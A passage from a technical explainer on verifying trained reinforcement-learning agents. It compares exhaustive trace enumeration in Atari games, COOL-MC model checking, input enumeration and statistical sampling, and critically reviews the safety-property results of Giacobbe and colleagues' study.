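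The tester has to decide what to compare. If the comparison leaves out something that affects the future, it merges states that should stay separate, and the result may be wrong. Including something irrelevant, such as the episode statistics in the list above, wastes time because it keeps states with identical futures separate. The step counter matters if a time limit ends the episode, but including it prevents merging traces that reach the same situation at different times. Even without it, such merging may be rare in Atari, because many games keep internal counters that advance every frame.

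Storage also becomes a problem because the table keeps growing, whereas a depth-first search can discard its old snapshots. Agents like those Lu and colleagues trained receive four greyscale pictures of 84 × 84 pixels. At one byte per pixel, these take up 28,224 bytes, about 220 times the console's memory. A program can save space by storing a short fingerprint of each state instead, but if two different states share a fingerprint, it will skip one of them. With a billion states and random 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of at least one such match is about 3%. With 128 bits it is negligible.

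The frame stack also delays merging. Suppose two traces reach the same emulator state at a decision, and the agent receives one new picture per decision. Without max-pooling, the newest picture is the same in both traces, but the three older ones may differ and take three more decisions, or 12 frames, to leave the stack. Max-pooling can add a fourth decision, because the newest picture may include pixels from the frame before the traces met.

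Until then, the agent may react differently in the two traces and make the games diverge again. Sticky actions can also split both traces, so the program explores matching branches twice before it can merge them. If the agent remembered its entire history, the program could never merge traces, because different histories never become identical.

### Building the chain from a written model

COOL-MC, a tool for checking trained agents, uses almost the same depth-first procedure. In each state, it gets one action from the policy and adds every next state that this action can lead to, with its probability, to a Markov chain (Gross, *COOL-MC*, 2026). It skips states that are already in the chain or are irrelevant to the question being checked. It then passes the finished chain to Storm, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in Markov chains.

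COOL-MC differs from the Atari method mainly in that it reads the next states from a model written in PRISM, a language for describing random systems. For example, a line in the model might define action a₀ as leading from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3. The tool therefore does not need to take snapshots or force outcomes. The model also declares every variable, so it is clear what the full state contains.

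Gross applied the tool to an agent that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Another paper on the tool, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), examines an agent that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. The table gives the size of the chain for several questions about the two agents.

| Event | Probability | States in chain | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 |
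| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 |
| Platelets run out within 200 steps | 0.029 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Platelet storage fills up within 200 steps | 0.0105 | 5,115 | 40,770 |

With every action still available, the bridge model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, and the platelet model has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. Fixing the policy removes over 99% of the transitions in both cases. The size of the bridge chain also depends on the question being checked. A bridge reaches poor condition long before it fails, and COOL-MC can stop exploring there, so the chain for poor condition has less than a fifth as many states as the one for failure.

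Merging identical states greatly reduces how much must be explored. If nobody repairs a bridge, its rating either stays the same or drops by one each year, so three bridges have up to eight outcomes a year. Over 20 years, that would make about 10¹⁸ traces, yet the chain for bridge failure has fewer than 28,000 states, and building and checking it took 51 seconds on an ordinary processor. Each state has only seven variables, and the agent has no memory that could keep otherwise identical states separate.

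The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the models. Gross warns that the bridge model uses artificial deterioration rates, so the failure probability of 3.55% doesn't describe any real bridge. In the platelet model, daily demand follows a distribution with no upper limit, which would give infinitely many outcomes. The paper cuts demand off at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities, which makes the chain finite but slightly distorts the largest peaks in demand.

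Papers on COOL-MC often call its results exact. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains more precisely that Storm calculates the probability numerically on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. This is still very different from estimating the probability from sampled runs. In a small tree such as the pit example, a program can avoid even rounding error by using fractions.

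COOL-MC also requires memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. The observation can differ from the state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model that numbers the possible conditions of a patient, but the agent receives 47 clinical features instead of the number. The chain tracks the numbered states, and the tool converts each one into features before the agent chooses an action. An Atari agent with a frame stack would fit this scheme only if the model's state also included the recent frames.

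### Enumerating inputs instead of traces

Some researchers use similar words for a different task. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe "enumeration-based verification", which finds the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, the task is to find

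Γ = {x ∈ X | f(x) ∈ Y}.

This calculation examines single decisions without involving the game, and the tester has to define in advance which actions are unsafe for which inputs. Trace enumeration examines whole runs and requires only a label for each state. In the survey's classification, it belongs with multi-step verification, which checks whether a run from a given set of starting states can ever reach an unsafe state.

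The two methods can disagree about the same agent. In the pit example, the unsafe action is to keep running at the edge. The agent chooses "jump" in both frames, so a search over those two inputs finds nothing wrong. The agent still falls in one game out of 16, because the game does not always execute the chosen action. Conversely, a search over all possible pictures might find one that makes the agent run into the pit, but enumerating traces would never find it if no game produces that picture.

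Input enumeration can therefore reveal problems in situations outside the tested game, such as a faulty camera image, but it takes a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, while an approximate one covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds. The computation that exact methods need grows rapidly with the number of inputs and the depth of the network, and an Atari agent that receives four pictures has 28,224 inputs.

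Agents with recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one decision to the next, pose a further difficulty because their actions depend on that memory as well as the current input. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods may consider memories that no real sequence of events could produce. Enumerating traces avoids this problem because the program obtains each memory by running the agent through an actual game. However, the program can rarely merge two traces with different histories, because they rarely leave exactly the same numbers in the network's memory.

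## The safety properties and what enumeration found in Atari agents

Enumeration finds every state an agent visits, but someone still has to write code to identify the unsafe ones. Giacobbe and colleagues did this by hand for 43 properties in about 30 games, then checked seven trained agents, which failed most of the checks. Some failures are more serious than others, because some properties rule out accidents, such as collisions, while others rule out anything less than perfect play.

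### Labelling functions

The labelling functions that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote use the history of actions, the screen images, the rewards and the number of lives left. In principle, a labelling function could read the console's 128 bytes of memory directly, since they hold nearly everything the game keeps track of, such as the position of a car or the heat of a gun. But a cartridge comes with no list of what each byte means, and the researchers found the memory difficult to interpret correctly even for simple properties.

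The simplest functions use the life counter, which ALE already reads from a fixed memory address, so the tester doesn't have to find that address. They mark a state unsafe when the counter drops. The same code works for every game with lives, and this property makes up much of the set. In *bounded prescience*, the study's code repository, 18 of the 33 different properties listed for the games from Alien to Jamesbond are "losing a life".

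Other functions use the score. In Boxing, the agent loses a point each time the opponent lands a punch, and 100 of these punches knock it out. It can't lose points any other way, so the function adds up the negative rewards and marks the state unsafe when the total reaches −100.

The paper calls this property Boxing:no-enemy-ko and describes it as not getting knocked out. In the repository, an agent violates the property of that name if the match ends without the agent knocking out its opponent. An agent that wins by 60 punches to 10 therefore satisfies the paper's definition but violates the repository's. The repository also has a property called knock-out, which fits the paper's description, and the conference poster lists both names. The paper probably attached the wrong name to its example.

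Some events can be recognised only from the screen. In Assault, the player shoots at alien ships and loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. The player also loses a life when hit by an enemy, so the life counter can't distinguish the two, and the code for Assault:overheat has to examine the picture. Giacobbe and colleagues' pixel-based functions check for particular colours in particular places or track objects across the screen. For overheating, the obvious place to check is the purple heat bar in the lower right corner.

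They call these pixel labels the most laborious and prone to mistakes. ALE's developers have already worked out where each game stores its lives and score, but a programmer writing a pixel label has to anticipate everything that might appear at the chosen pixels. An explosion might cover part of an object, for example, or the game might draw the object only in every other frame.

Enumeration does not correct wrong labels. If the code cannot detect overheating, it misses it in all 30 runs, and the agent looks perfectly safe. If the code labels an ordinary frame as a violation, and that frame occurs in every game, every agent fails. In Assault, a tester can catch some of these errors by comparing two labels. The player always loses a life after overheating, so an overheating label without a drop in the life counter must be wrong. To find missed violations, the tester can list the lost lives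 that the code did not label as overheating and watch the moments before each one.

### Shallow and minimal properties

The properties differ greatly in difficulty, so Giacobbe and colleagues single out two groups that they expect agents to satisfy.

A property is shallow if recent actions always cause its violations. More precisely, for any unsafe state on a trace, a safe strategy must exist from some state at most 10 frames earlier. Assault:overheat qualifies because the player can stop firing, even in the last frame before the gun overheats. In DoubleDunk, a basketball game that penalises players for stepping off the court, a player near the line can move the other way. Ten frames last a sixth of a second at 60 frames a second, so an agent needs no long-term plan to satisfy a shallow property.

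The definition considers one property at a time. Gravitar:fuel, which prohibits running out of fuel, is listed as shallow, presumably because a pilot can stop using the engine at the last moment. The ship may then crash, but that would violate a different property.

Giacobbe and colleagues define minimal properties in two ways. In the full paper, a property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach at least 10% of the human reference score. In the conference abstract, a property is minimal if random agents satisfy it more than half the time. The first definition concerns how much a property matters to the score and the second how easy it is to satisfy, so a property may meet only one of them.

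The full paper's example is Bowling:no-hit, which marks a state as unsafe if the ball misses all the pins. It is minimal but not shallow, because the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses. Taken literally, the property doesn't quite fit the paper's definition, because a single complete miss makes the run unsafe even though a player can miss once and still score well.

The published lists don't fully agree on which properties belong to which group:

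| Property | Unsafe event | Repository | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault:overheat | Losing a life from overheating | Shallow | Shallow |
| DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds | Stepping off the court | Shallow | Shallow |
| Gravitar:fuel | Running out of fuel | Shallow | Shallow |
| DoubleDunk:shoot-bf-clear | Losing the ball by shooting too early | Shallow | Neither |
| Bowling:no-hit | Missing all pins | Minimal | Minimal |
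| Boxing:knock-out | Getting knocked out | Minimal | Minimal |
| Boxing:lose | Losing the match | Minimal | Minimal |
| FishingDerby:lose | Not beating the opponent | Neither | Minimal |

The poster also describes Seaquest:early-surface as shallow. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the property concerns surfacing too soon.

### The agents and the runs

Giacobbe and colleagues began with 29 learning algorithms. They included every algorithm with an implementation for ALE or Gym, every one with a top-five score on a Gym leaderboard, and others that researchers often used for comparison. They ranked the algorithms by the number of games in which each was among the five best. To avoid making training mistakes, they then kept only those with published agents that were already trained and benchmarked. This left A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow, and they added the older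 DQN for comparison.

DQN's network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Training reduces the average of

(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The expression contains no safety label. If a car hits the chicken in Freeway, the collision affects training only through the points the agent goes on to earn or miss.

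Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. IQN estimates the range of rewards that might follow an action instead of only the average, and Ape-X learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. A3C also uses parallel copies, but it learns the probability of choosing each action directly, so the study's A3C results apply to a deterministic version of the agent.

The study covers seven agents because some algorithms came in more than one implementation. For example, it includes one DQN agent from Atari Zoo and another from ChainerRL, two published collections of trained agents.

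Each agent played every game from the 30 no-op starts. Giacobbe and colleagues limited episodes to five minutes, shorter than in the original DQN evaluation, so they could run more of them. Lives lost after five minutes therefore aren't counted.

By "all traces", the paper means these 30 deterministic runs for each agent and game, without sticky actions or random frame skips.

With seven agents and 31 games, the experiment needs 6,510 runs, or at most 117 million frames. At ALE's 2012 speed, the emulation alone would take about five and a half hours.

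The study records whether an agent satisfies a property and also its degree of safety, the share of its 30 runs without a violation. An agent that loses one life in one of its 30 runs fails the property but has a degree of safety of about 97%.

### Results

Checking seven agents against 43 properties each required 301 analyses. The agent satisfied the property in 72 of these (24%), an average of about 10 properties per agent. IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X.

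All seven agents violated the same 24 of the 43 properties and satisfied the same four. Those four account for 28 of the 72 successes. Results varied on the remaining 15 properties, and on average about three agents satisfied each one.

Agents often failed properties that people do not find hard. Some agents got through all their runs in a game without losing a life, yet every agent let the gun overheat in Assault. Three shallow properties were each violated by at least one agent, and all seven agents violated one of the three. The claim in the paper's introduction that all agents violate "many" simple properties is less careful.

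Agents trained with the same algorithm also differed. Giacobbe and colleagues cite the two DQN implementations as evidence that safety depends on poorly understood details of training. They watched individual runs and report that agents often handled a dangerous situation well and then failed in an easier one.

Safe runs and reward went together, with a correlation of 0.69. To combine different games, the study rescales each score as

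Rₙ = 100 × (R − Rᵣ)/(Rₕ − Rᵣ),

where R is the agent's score, Rᵣ the average score of a random agent and Rₕ a recorded human average. A random agent therefore gets 0 and the human average is 100. The human players had longer episodes, so an agent that reaches 100 in five minutes has done better than they did.

How much evidence this correlation provides depends on how many independent points it is based on. With only seven agent averages, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.95, which includes zero. With 301 independent points it would be about 0.63 to 0.74, but an agent's results on different properties are not independent. Some correlation is also built in, because several labels come directly from the score and losing lives usually cuts a game short.

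In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that their properties are "robust and insensitive" to the randomness in the game and agent. Another possible explanation is that a five-minute game contains so many opportunities to lose a life that a moderately careless agent will lose one in nearly every run. In some games, the 30 runs may also be nearly identical. Machado and colleagues found that initial idle frames have no effect in Freeway, and if so, an agent's runs there must be all safe or all unsafe. An error in the labelling code could produce the same pattern. These all-or-none results also affect how many games a tester would need to sample to find a violation, but only under this mild form of randomness.

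The conference abstract reports a slightly different experiment:

| | Full paper | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 43 | 42 |
| Games | 31 (30 in one passage) | 31 |
| Agents | 7 | 6 |
| Algorithms | A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN, Rainbow | A3C, DQN, IQN, Rainbow |
| Properties that every agent violated | 24 | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4, of which 3 minimal | 4, all minimal |

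The repository mentions nine trained agents, more than either version of the paper. Its list of properties also repeats some entries, including three identical lines for losing a life in DemonAttack, so counting the lines overstates the number of properties.

The last row of the table probably reflects the change in the definition of "minimal". FishingDerby:lose is unclassified in the repository but minimal on the poster. If it was the fourth property that every agent satisfied, the old definition would have excluded it from the minimal group and the new one would have included it.

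The definition also affects how to explain the agents' success on these properties. The full paper argues that training rewards progress, so agents learn to satisfy minimal properties as a side effect. But if random agents satisfy them more than half the time, as in the abstract, much of the trained agents' success may come from the properties being easy to satisfy.

### Whether most agents satisfy most properties

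Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, so no agent could have satisfied more than 19 (44%), and on average agents satisfied 24%. These results do not support the full paper's conclusion, which suggests that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time" and that violations are relatively rare.

The conference results lead to the same conclusion. Six agents satisfied each of the four minimal properties, which makes 24 successes. Another 14 properties each had at least one satisfying agent and, according to the poster, no more than four, which adds 14 to 56 successes. The total is therefore 38 to 80 of the 252 agent-property combinations, or 15% to 32%.

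"Most of the time" could instead refer to the share of safe runs. An agent that stayed safe in 29 of 30 runs for most properties would fit the description even if it strictly satisfied none of them. But few results were close to full satisfaction, and the paper also reports that no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. DQN had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN, which had the most safe runs overall, had none for 21. Both agents still had no safe runs for those properties after Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield with a five-step lookahead.

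The claim might be true if "time" is measured in frames. An agent that loses three lives in a five-minute game is in a state marked unsafe for three of 18,000 frames, so it is safe 99.98% of the time. But almost any agent would look safe by that measure, including one that dies repeatedly. The study was meant to test whether violations ever occur, so a high share of safe frames does not make an agent safe.

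Giacobbe and colleagues describe their results much more negatively elsewhere than in the conclusion. In the full paper's abstract, they write that the best agents "reliably satisfy only very few properties", and the paper's earlier title, listed in the repository, is *Deep RL Does Not Learn to be Safe*. Both fit the numbers better than the conclusion does.

### Later uses of the labels

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the enumeration with newer agents. Later studies that reuse the labels count violations in sampled play, mostly during training.

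In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) used labels for Assault and Seaquest to train a new kind of shield. Their unshielded agent was DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it. This agent committed 11,726 violations in Assault and 15,697 in Seaquest over 40 million frames of training. They trained each agent only once, so some of the difference between agents could be due to chance.

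*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moved to five games and a newer agent, DreamerV3. It also trained IQN and Rainbow, two of the algorithms from the original study. Each agent had 10 million decisions of four frames each, and the games used sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25. The table gives the number of violations for the agents without a shield.

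| Game | Forbidden events | DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Enemy hit, overheating | 18,745 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | Leaving the court, shooting too early | 877,499 | 188,363 | Did not converge |
| Enduro | Hitting another car | 167,933 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | Losing a life, losing energy | 427,476 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | Surfacing without a diver, enemy hit, running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

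These numbers include early training, when an agent plays almost at random, so they don't measure whether the finished agents were safe. An agent could commit thousands of violations while learning and none afterwards. The numbers also don't give a failure rate per game. Newer training methods did not eliminate violations during learning. DreamerV3 had fewer violations than IQN in Assault and more in the other four games.

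Goodall and Belardinelli returned to Seaquest in *RECREG* (2026), with DreamerV3 and five training runs per agent. Their new properties depend on the order of events as well as the current state. One requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A 31-state automaton tracks the deadline. Anyone enumerating traces for such a property would have to include the automaton's state in the full state, because two identical screens can have different amounts of time left.

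The labels also gained some authority as others reused them. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective", while Goodall and Belardinelli describe the same properties as constraints "provided by domain experts".

### Safety or skill

*RECREG* uses the standard definition of a safety property, under which any violation occurs within a finite part of a run and cannot be undone by what follows. "Never hit another car" is a safety property because nothing after a collision can undo it. "Always bowl a strike" is also one, because the first throw that leaves a pin standing violates it permanently, though unlike the first example it has nothing to do with safety in the ordinary sense.

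Giacobbe and colleagues include the property Bowling:no-strike, which marks any failure to score a strike as unsafe. They acknowledge that some of their properties require nearly perfect play, but believe a highly reliable agent should satisfy all of them at all times. If each of the 30 runs contains ten turns, an agent has to bowl 300 strikes without a miss to satisfy Bowling:no-strike. An agent that bowls a strike 99% of the time, with independent throws, would have about a 5% chance of passing.

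One way to separate safety from skill is to ask whether an agent could satisfy the property by doing nothing. A gun that never fires cannot overheat, and a chicken that stays on the pavement in Freeway does not get hit, so these properties require restraint. Bowling:no-strike, FishingDerby:lose and the repository's version of Boxing:no-enemy-ko require success, and an idle agent would fail all three. Avoiding the loss of a life often takes both caution and ability, as in Assault, where a laser will eventually hit a player who does nothing. In Breakout, a player loses a life simply by missing the ball.

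This affects what the 24 universal failures show. Many of the 43 properties concern losing a life, and an agent that loses one within five minutes may simply not be good enough at the game. A comparison with human players would help, since a person who occasionally misses the ball in Breakout isn't considered unsafe. The repository has an option for testing the properties with a human player, but the published results compare only trained agents.

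The shallow properties are better evidence of a safety problem. An agent that overheats its gun could have avoided it by releasing the button, which takes no skill. All seven agents overheated the gun in at least one run, although some of the same algorithms produced agents that could survive much harder situations in other games. Even this doesn't prove the agents were unable to avoid overheating, because they may have learned that rapid fire earns enough points to be worth losing an occasional life.

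It is therefore important whether violations lower an agent's score. Giacobbe and colleagues conjectured that satisfying their properties helps an agent score well, and the correlation of 0.69 is consistent with that. However, their shielded agents scored only marginally higher on average, despite violating fewer properties. They suggest that this small gain is one reason training on rewards fails to prevent violations. If the properties measured only skill at scoring, removing violations should have raised the scores more.

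The later training results also show that agents with nearly equal best scores can differ in how often they violate safety properties. In Enduro, DreamerV3, IQN and Rainbow reached best scores between 2,369 and 2,383, but DreamerV3 hit other cars about 55% more often than Rainbow. In DoubleDunk, DreamerV3 and IQN both reached a best score of 24, but DreamerV3 had more than four times as many violations. The comparison is rough because the scores come from each agent's best single game, while the violations come from all of training.

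In other games, a property may largely describe good play. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that reward and safety were "suitably aligned" in their five games, but note that this might not hold elsewhere. One property in *RECREG* requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. They describe it as close to ideal gameplay and report that DreamerV3 rarely violated it even without a safety constraint. A low violation rate on such a property is weak evidence that an agent would stay within a limit that lowers its score.

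Seaquest also shows how much a safety property depends on who writes it. In their first paper, Goodall and Belardinelli labelled it unsafe to surface with fewer than six divers while oxygen was plentiful, because this makes the game unnecessarily harder. Their second paper requires only that a diver be on board. The 30-step deadline in *RECREG* even requires an early return, after about two seconds of play if each step lasts four frames. A submarine that picks up its first diver with a full oxygen tank would almost certainly have to violate either the six-diver rule or the 30-step deadline.

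## What complete enumeration adds to sampled episodes

In the Atari study, an agent that violated a property usually did so in every run, so a tester could have found most of the failures by watching a single game. Complete enumeration adds more in the 72 analyses in which an agent passed. Giacobbe and colleagues could conclude that there were no violations under their conditions, whereas a tester who saw none in 30 randomly drawn episodes could conclude only that violations are probably uncommon.

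### From a clean enumeration to a claim of safety

That stronger claim rests on four premises:

1. The tester's list contains every random event that can affect a run, with all its possible outcomes.
2. A saved state contains everything that affects the rest of the run.
3. The agent always chooses the same action in the same full state.
4. The labelling function marks every unsafe state as unsafe.

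If all four are true and the program found no unsafe state, the agent cannot violate the property within the time limit. Every possible run begins in a listed starting state, which the program has labelled. In any state the program has reached, the agent can choose only one action, and the program has executed it with every outcome that the random events allow, so it has also labelled every possible next state. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the program has labelled every state in each run up to its end or cut-off.

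The list of random events is the hardest premise to defend, because the program gives no warning when an event is missing. It never executes that event, so it reports no failures from it. If the enumerated traces give a failure rate of x, and unlisted events affect a fraction δ of real episodes, the true failure rate is at most x + δ. When the enumerated traces contain no failures, leaving out one of 31 equally likely starts raises this limit from zero to 1/31, or 3.2%. Leaving out sticky actions makes δ practically 1 and the limit useless, because an agent that changes its action 900 times in an episode has a chance of about 10⁻¹¹² of avoiding every delay.

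An incomplete snapshot matters only if the program restores it, and the program does not need to restore snapshots when only the start is random. In a branching search, an incomplete snapshot can make a finding of no violations worthless, as when a snapshot of the pit example omitted the last executed action. Any violation that the tester can reproduce from the reset is still genuine.

The agent may also be less predictable than the check assumes. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) treats its trained agents as random partly because a policy may have to break ties between actions. If the agent departs from its usual choice with probability at most η at each of n decisions, the failure rate rises by at most nη. With η at one in a million and 4,500 decisions, the bound is 0.45%. An agent tested with 5% random actions departs from its preferred choice about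 190 times in a five-minute episode, so enumerating its deterministic version proves almost nothing about the agent as tested.

A tester can check the list, the snapshots and the agent's determinism together by running the unmodified software and comparing each episode with the enumerated traces. An episode that matches no trace shows that the enumeration missed something. If 1,000 episodes all match, the tester can be 95% confident that unlisted events affect no more than about 0.3% of episodes on that machine. Without other evidence for the premises, the tester should then report a failure rate of up to 0.3% instead of zero, though reading the source code can justify a stronger claim.

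This comparison does not test the labels, because the same code marks both the episodes and the enumerated traces. If that code is wrong, the enumeration is still exact about what the code marks as unsafe, but that may not be what the tester meant. Sampling has the same weakness, but it doesn't depend on the other three premises. The software draws its own random events, so nobody has to list them, and the tester restores no snapshots. Apart from correct labels, sampling requires only that the tested episodes resemble those in which people will use the agent.

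Proving that an agent can fail is also much easier than proving that it can't, because one reproducible run is enough if a person watching it agrees that the marked state is unsafe. The 229 failed analyses in the Atari study would therefore remain valid even if the list of random events were incomplete, but the 72 passes would not.

### Thirty starts, listed or drawn at random

Suppose a game has 30 equally likely starts and no randomness afterwards. If a tester draws 30 starts at random, with repeats possible, the chance of missing any particular start is (29/30)³⁰, or 36%, so the sample covers about 19 of the 30 starts on average. Seeing all 30 takes 30 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30) ≈ 120 episodes on average, and a 95% chance of seeing them all takes about 190.

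Whether this matters depends on how many of the starts lead to a violation:

| Failing starts | Failure rate | Chance that 30 random episodes miss them all | Episodes for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 36% | 89 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 13% | 44 |
| 3 | 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 15 | 50% | About 1 in a billion | 5 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

When many starts fail, a few random episodes are enough to find a failure. But when the list of starts is short, a tester can still do better by running them in random order without repeats and stopping at the first failure. If one start in a list of 30 fails, this takes 15.5 runs on average, compared with 30 when drawing with repeats. If three fail, it takes 7.75 runs on average, compared with 10.

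The difference is greater when no failure turns up. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 30 episodes without a failure, the bound is 9.5%. Since the failure rate in this game must be a multiple of 1/30, the sample rules out three or more failing starts at 95% confidence, but not one or two. Running each of the 30 starts without a failure shows that the rate is zero.

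Testing many properties weakens the statistical bound further. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a tester calculates many intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong is much higher than the error permitted for each, and corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among them. The Atari study made 301 analyses. To be 95% confident in all of them, a sampling tester could allow each an error of only 0.05/301, which would raise the bound after 30 clean episodes from 9.5% to 25%. Enumeration needs no such correction because its results have no sampling error.

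The pit example shows the same difference for randomness during play. The agent falls into the pit in one game out of 16, so the probability that 30 random games include no fall is (15/16)³⁰, or 14%. Enumeration gave the exact probability of a fall from three short traces. A tester using sampling would need about 2,250 games to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

### What sampling does better

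The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) does not depend on the number of states or traces. After 1,000 clean episodes, it is about 0.3%, whether the game has 30 possible runs or 10³⁰⁰. D'Argenio and colleagues note that sampling also needs only constant memory and can easily handle models with billions of states. Complete search is infeasible for a v5 Atari environment with sticky actions, but 1,000 clean episodes still give this bound.

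Sampled episodes also mostly follow likely traces, while a depth-first search may spend hours on combinations of events that will never occur in practice. If the user only needs to know that fewer than 1% of episodes fail, about 300 sampled episodes without a failure are enough.

Sampling requires many episodes when the acceptable failure rate is very small. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million episodes, a tester needs about three million episodes without a failure. Suppose an agent fails only if sticky actions completely cancel three decisions in a row, each with probability 1/256. The combined probability is about 1 in 17 million, so a tester would need to sample that situation around 50 million times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Enumerating the possible outcomes of the three decisions from a snapshot takes at most 5³ = 125 short traces.

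Complete enumeration is worthwhile when someone needs proof that no failure exists, when failures are rare but would be serious, or when an exact failure rate matters. In each case, the set of traces must also be small enough to enumerate in full. For a first look at a new agent, a handful of random episodes is the better choice.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking turns sampled runs into a statement with a known margin of error. The tester simulates n runs, checks the property on each and calculates a confidence interval for the probability that it holds. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − α:

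n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs, regardless of the system or the true probability. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many. The pit example takes only 2,250 games because its calculation uses the low failure rate.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes statistical model checking as very efficient for Markov chains with a time limit. A trained agent playing a five-minute Atari episode is such a case. Without a time limit, the tester has to decide when a finite run is long enough to show that the agent will never fail. According to Ashok and colleagues, one earlier algorithm for unlimited runs would have taken longer than the age of the universe to make its first update, even on some systems with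 12 states. Their own algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, but the tester has to supply a lower bound on the smallest transition probability.

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. Their test problem was Racetrack, in which a car on a grid must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver chooses an acceleration, which with some probability has no effect. A written model of the game specifies these probabilities but leaves the driver's choices open. The simulator gives the current situation to the network, which returns an acceleration, and then determines at random whether that acceleration takes effect. Each run continues until the car finishes or crashes. Many runs give an interval for the probability of each outcome. The project's page, Perspicuous Computing's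 *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, stresses that the method treats the network as a black box, as the Atari check did.

Unlike COOL-MC, this method never builds the whole Markov chain, so it can handle larger models, but its results have a margin of error. Gros and colleagues later extended the work with experiments on larger instances and on networks at different stages of training.

The written model also lets Gros and colleagues compare the network with the optimal policy, which ordinary model checking can calculate from the model. Runs of the trained agent alone cannot provide this comparison. If the best possible driver crashes in 5% of races and the network in 6%, most of the risk comes from the track. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) makes this precise for any state s by defining the highest and lowest probabilities of satisfying a property within n steps that any policy can achieve.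 When the two are equal, the agent's choices no longer affect that probability. A tester should look first at states where they are far apart, because a bad decision there can make a large difference.

These benefits require someone to write the model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists this as the method's main requirement, since the existing software needs a formal model it can execute. For an Atari game, a tester can calculate the same intervals by running the emulator instead, but the emulator does not reveal the best achievable result.

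*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives a reason to test complete games instead of single decisions. It considers a network trained to imitate an expert at Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. The network copies the expert everywhere except on one square, where it steps into a hole. On a 64-square map, it would agree with the expert on 98% of squares, yet it could fail every game if the bad square lay on its usual route. The paper recommends simulating complete games with both the expert and the network and comparing their average rewards. This sampling works well if the route often crosses the bad square, but it can miss the failure for thousands of games if the player gets there only after an unusual series of slips.

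Newer work samples policies as well as runs. D'Argenio and colleagues look for the best trade-offs between several goals, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery. They represent each policy by a 32-bit number. To choose an action, the program hashes this number together with the current state to get an apparently random but repeatable choice. The method produced useful results for models too large for Storm, the program that COOL-MC relies on. In finite time, however, it can show that certain trade-offs are possible but not that no better ones exist, because the program may never have sampled the best policy. This problem doesn't arise when a tester checks one trained agent, because the policy is already fixed.

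### Searching for failures

Random episodes rarely visit situations that the agent usually avoids. Search-based testing goes looking for them.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. They first ran a depth-first search on the game without the agents. The search tries an action, continues from the result and goes back whenever Mario dies, until it finds a sequence that completes the level. The places where it had to go back reveal what they call boundary states, from which Mario can still survive but one action can make death certain.

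The tester then replays the recorded inputs up to each boundary state, lets the agent play for 40 steps and counts a failure if Mario dies. A second set of tests starts slightly before or after each boundary state, and a third covers every combination of the last k actions before that state. The tester runs each test ten times because the game and the agent may both behave randomly.

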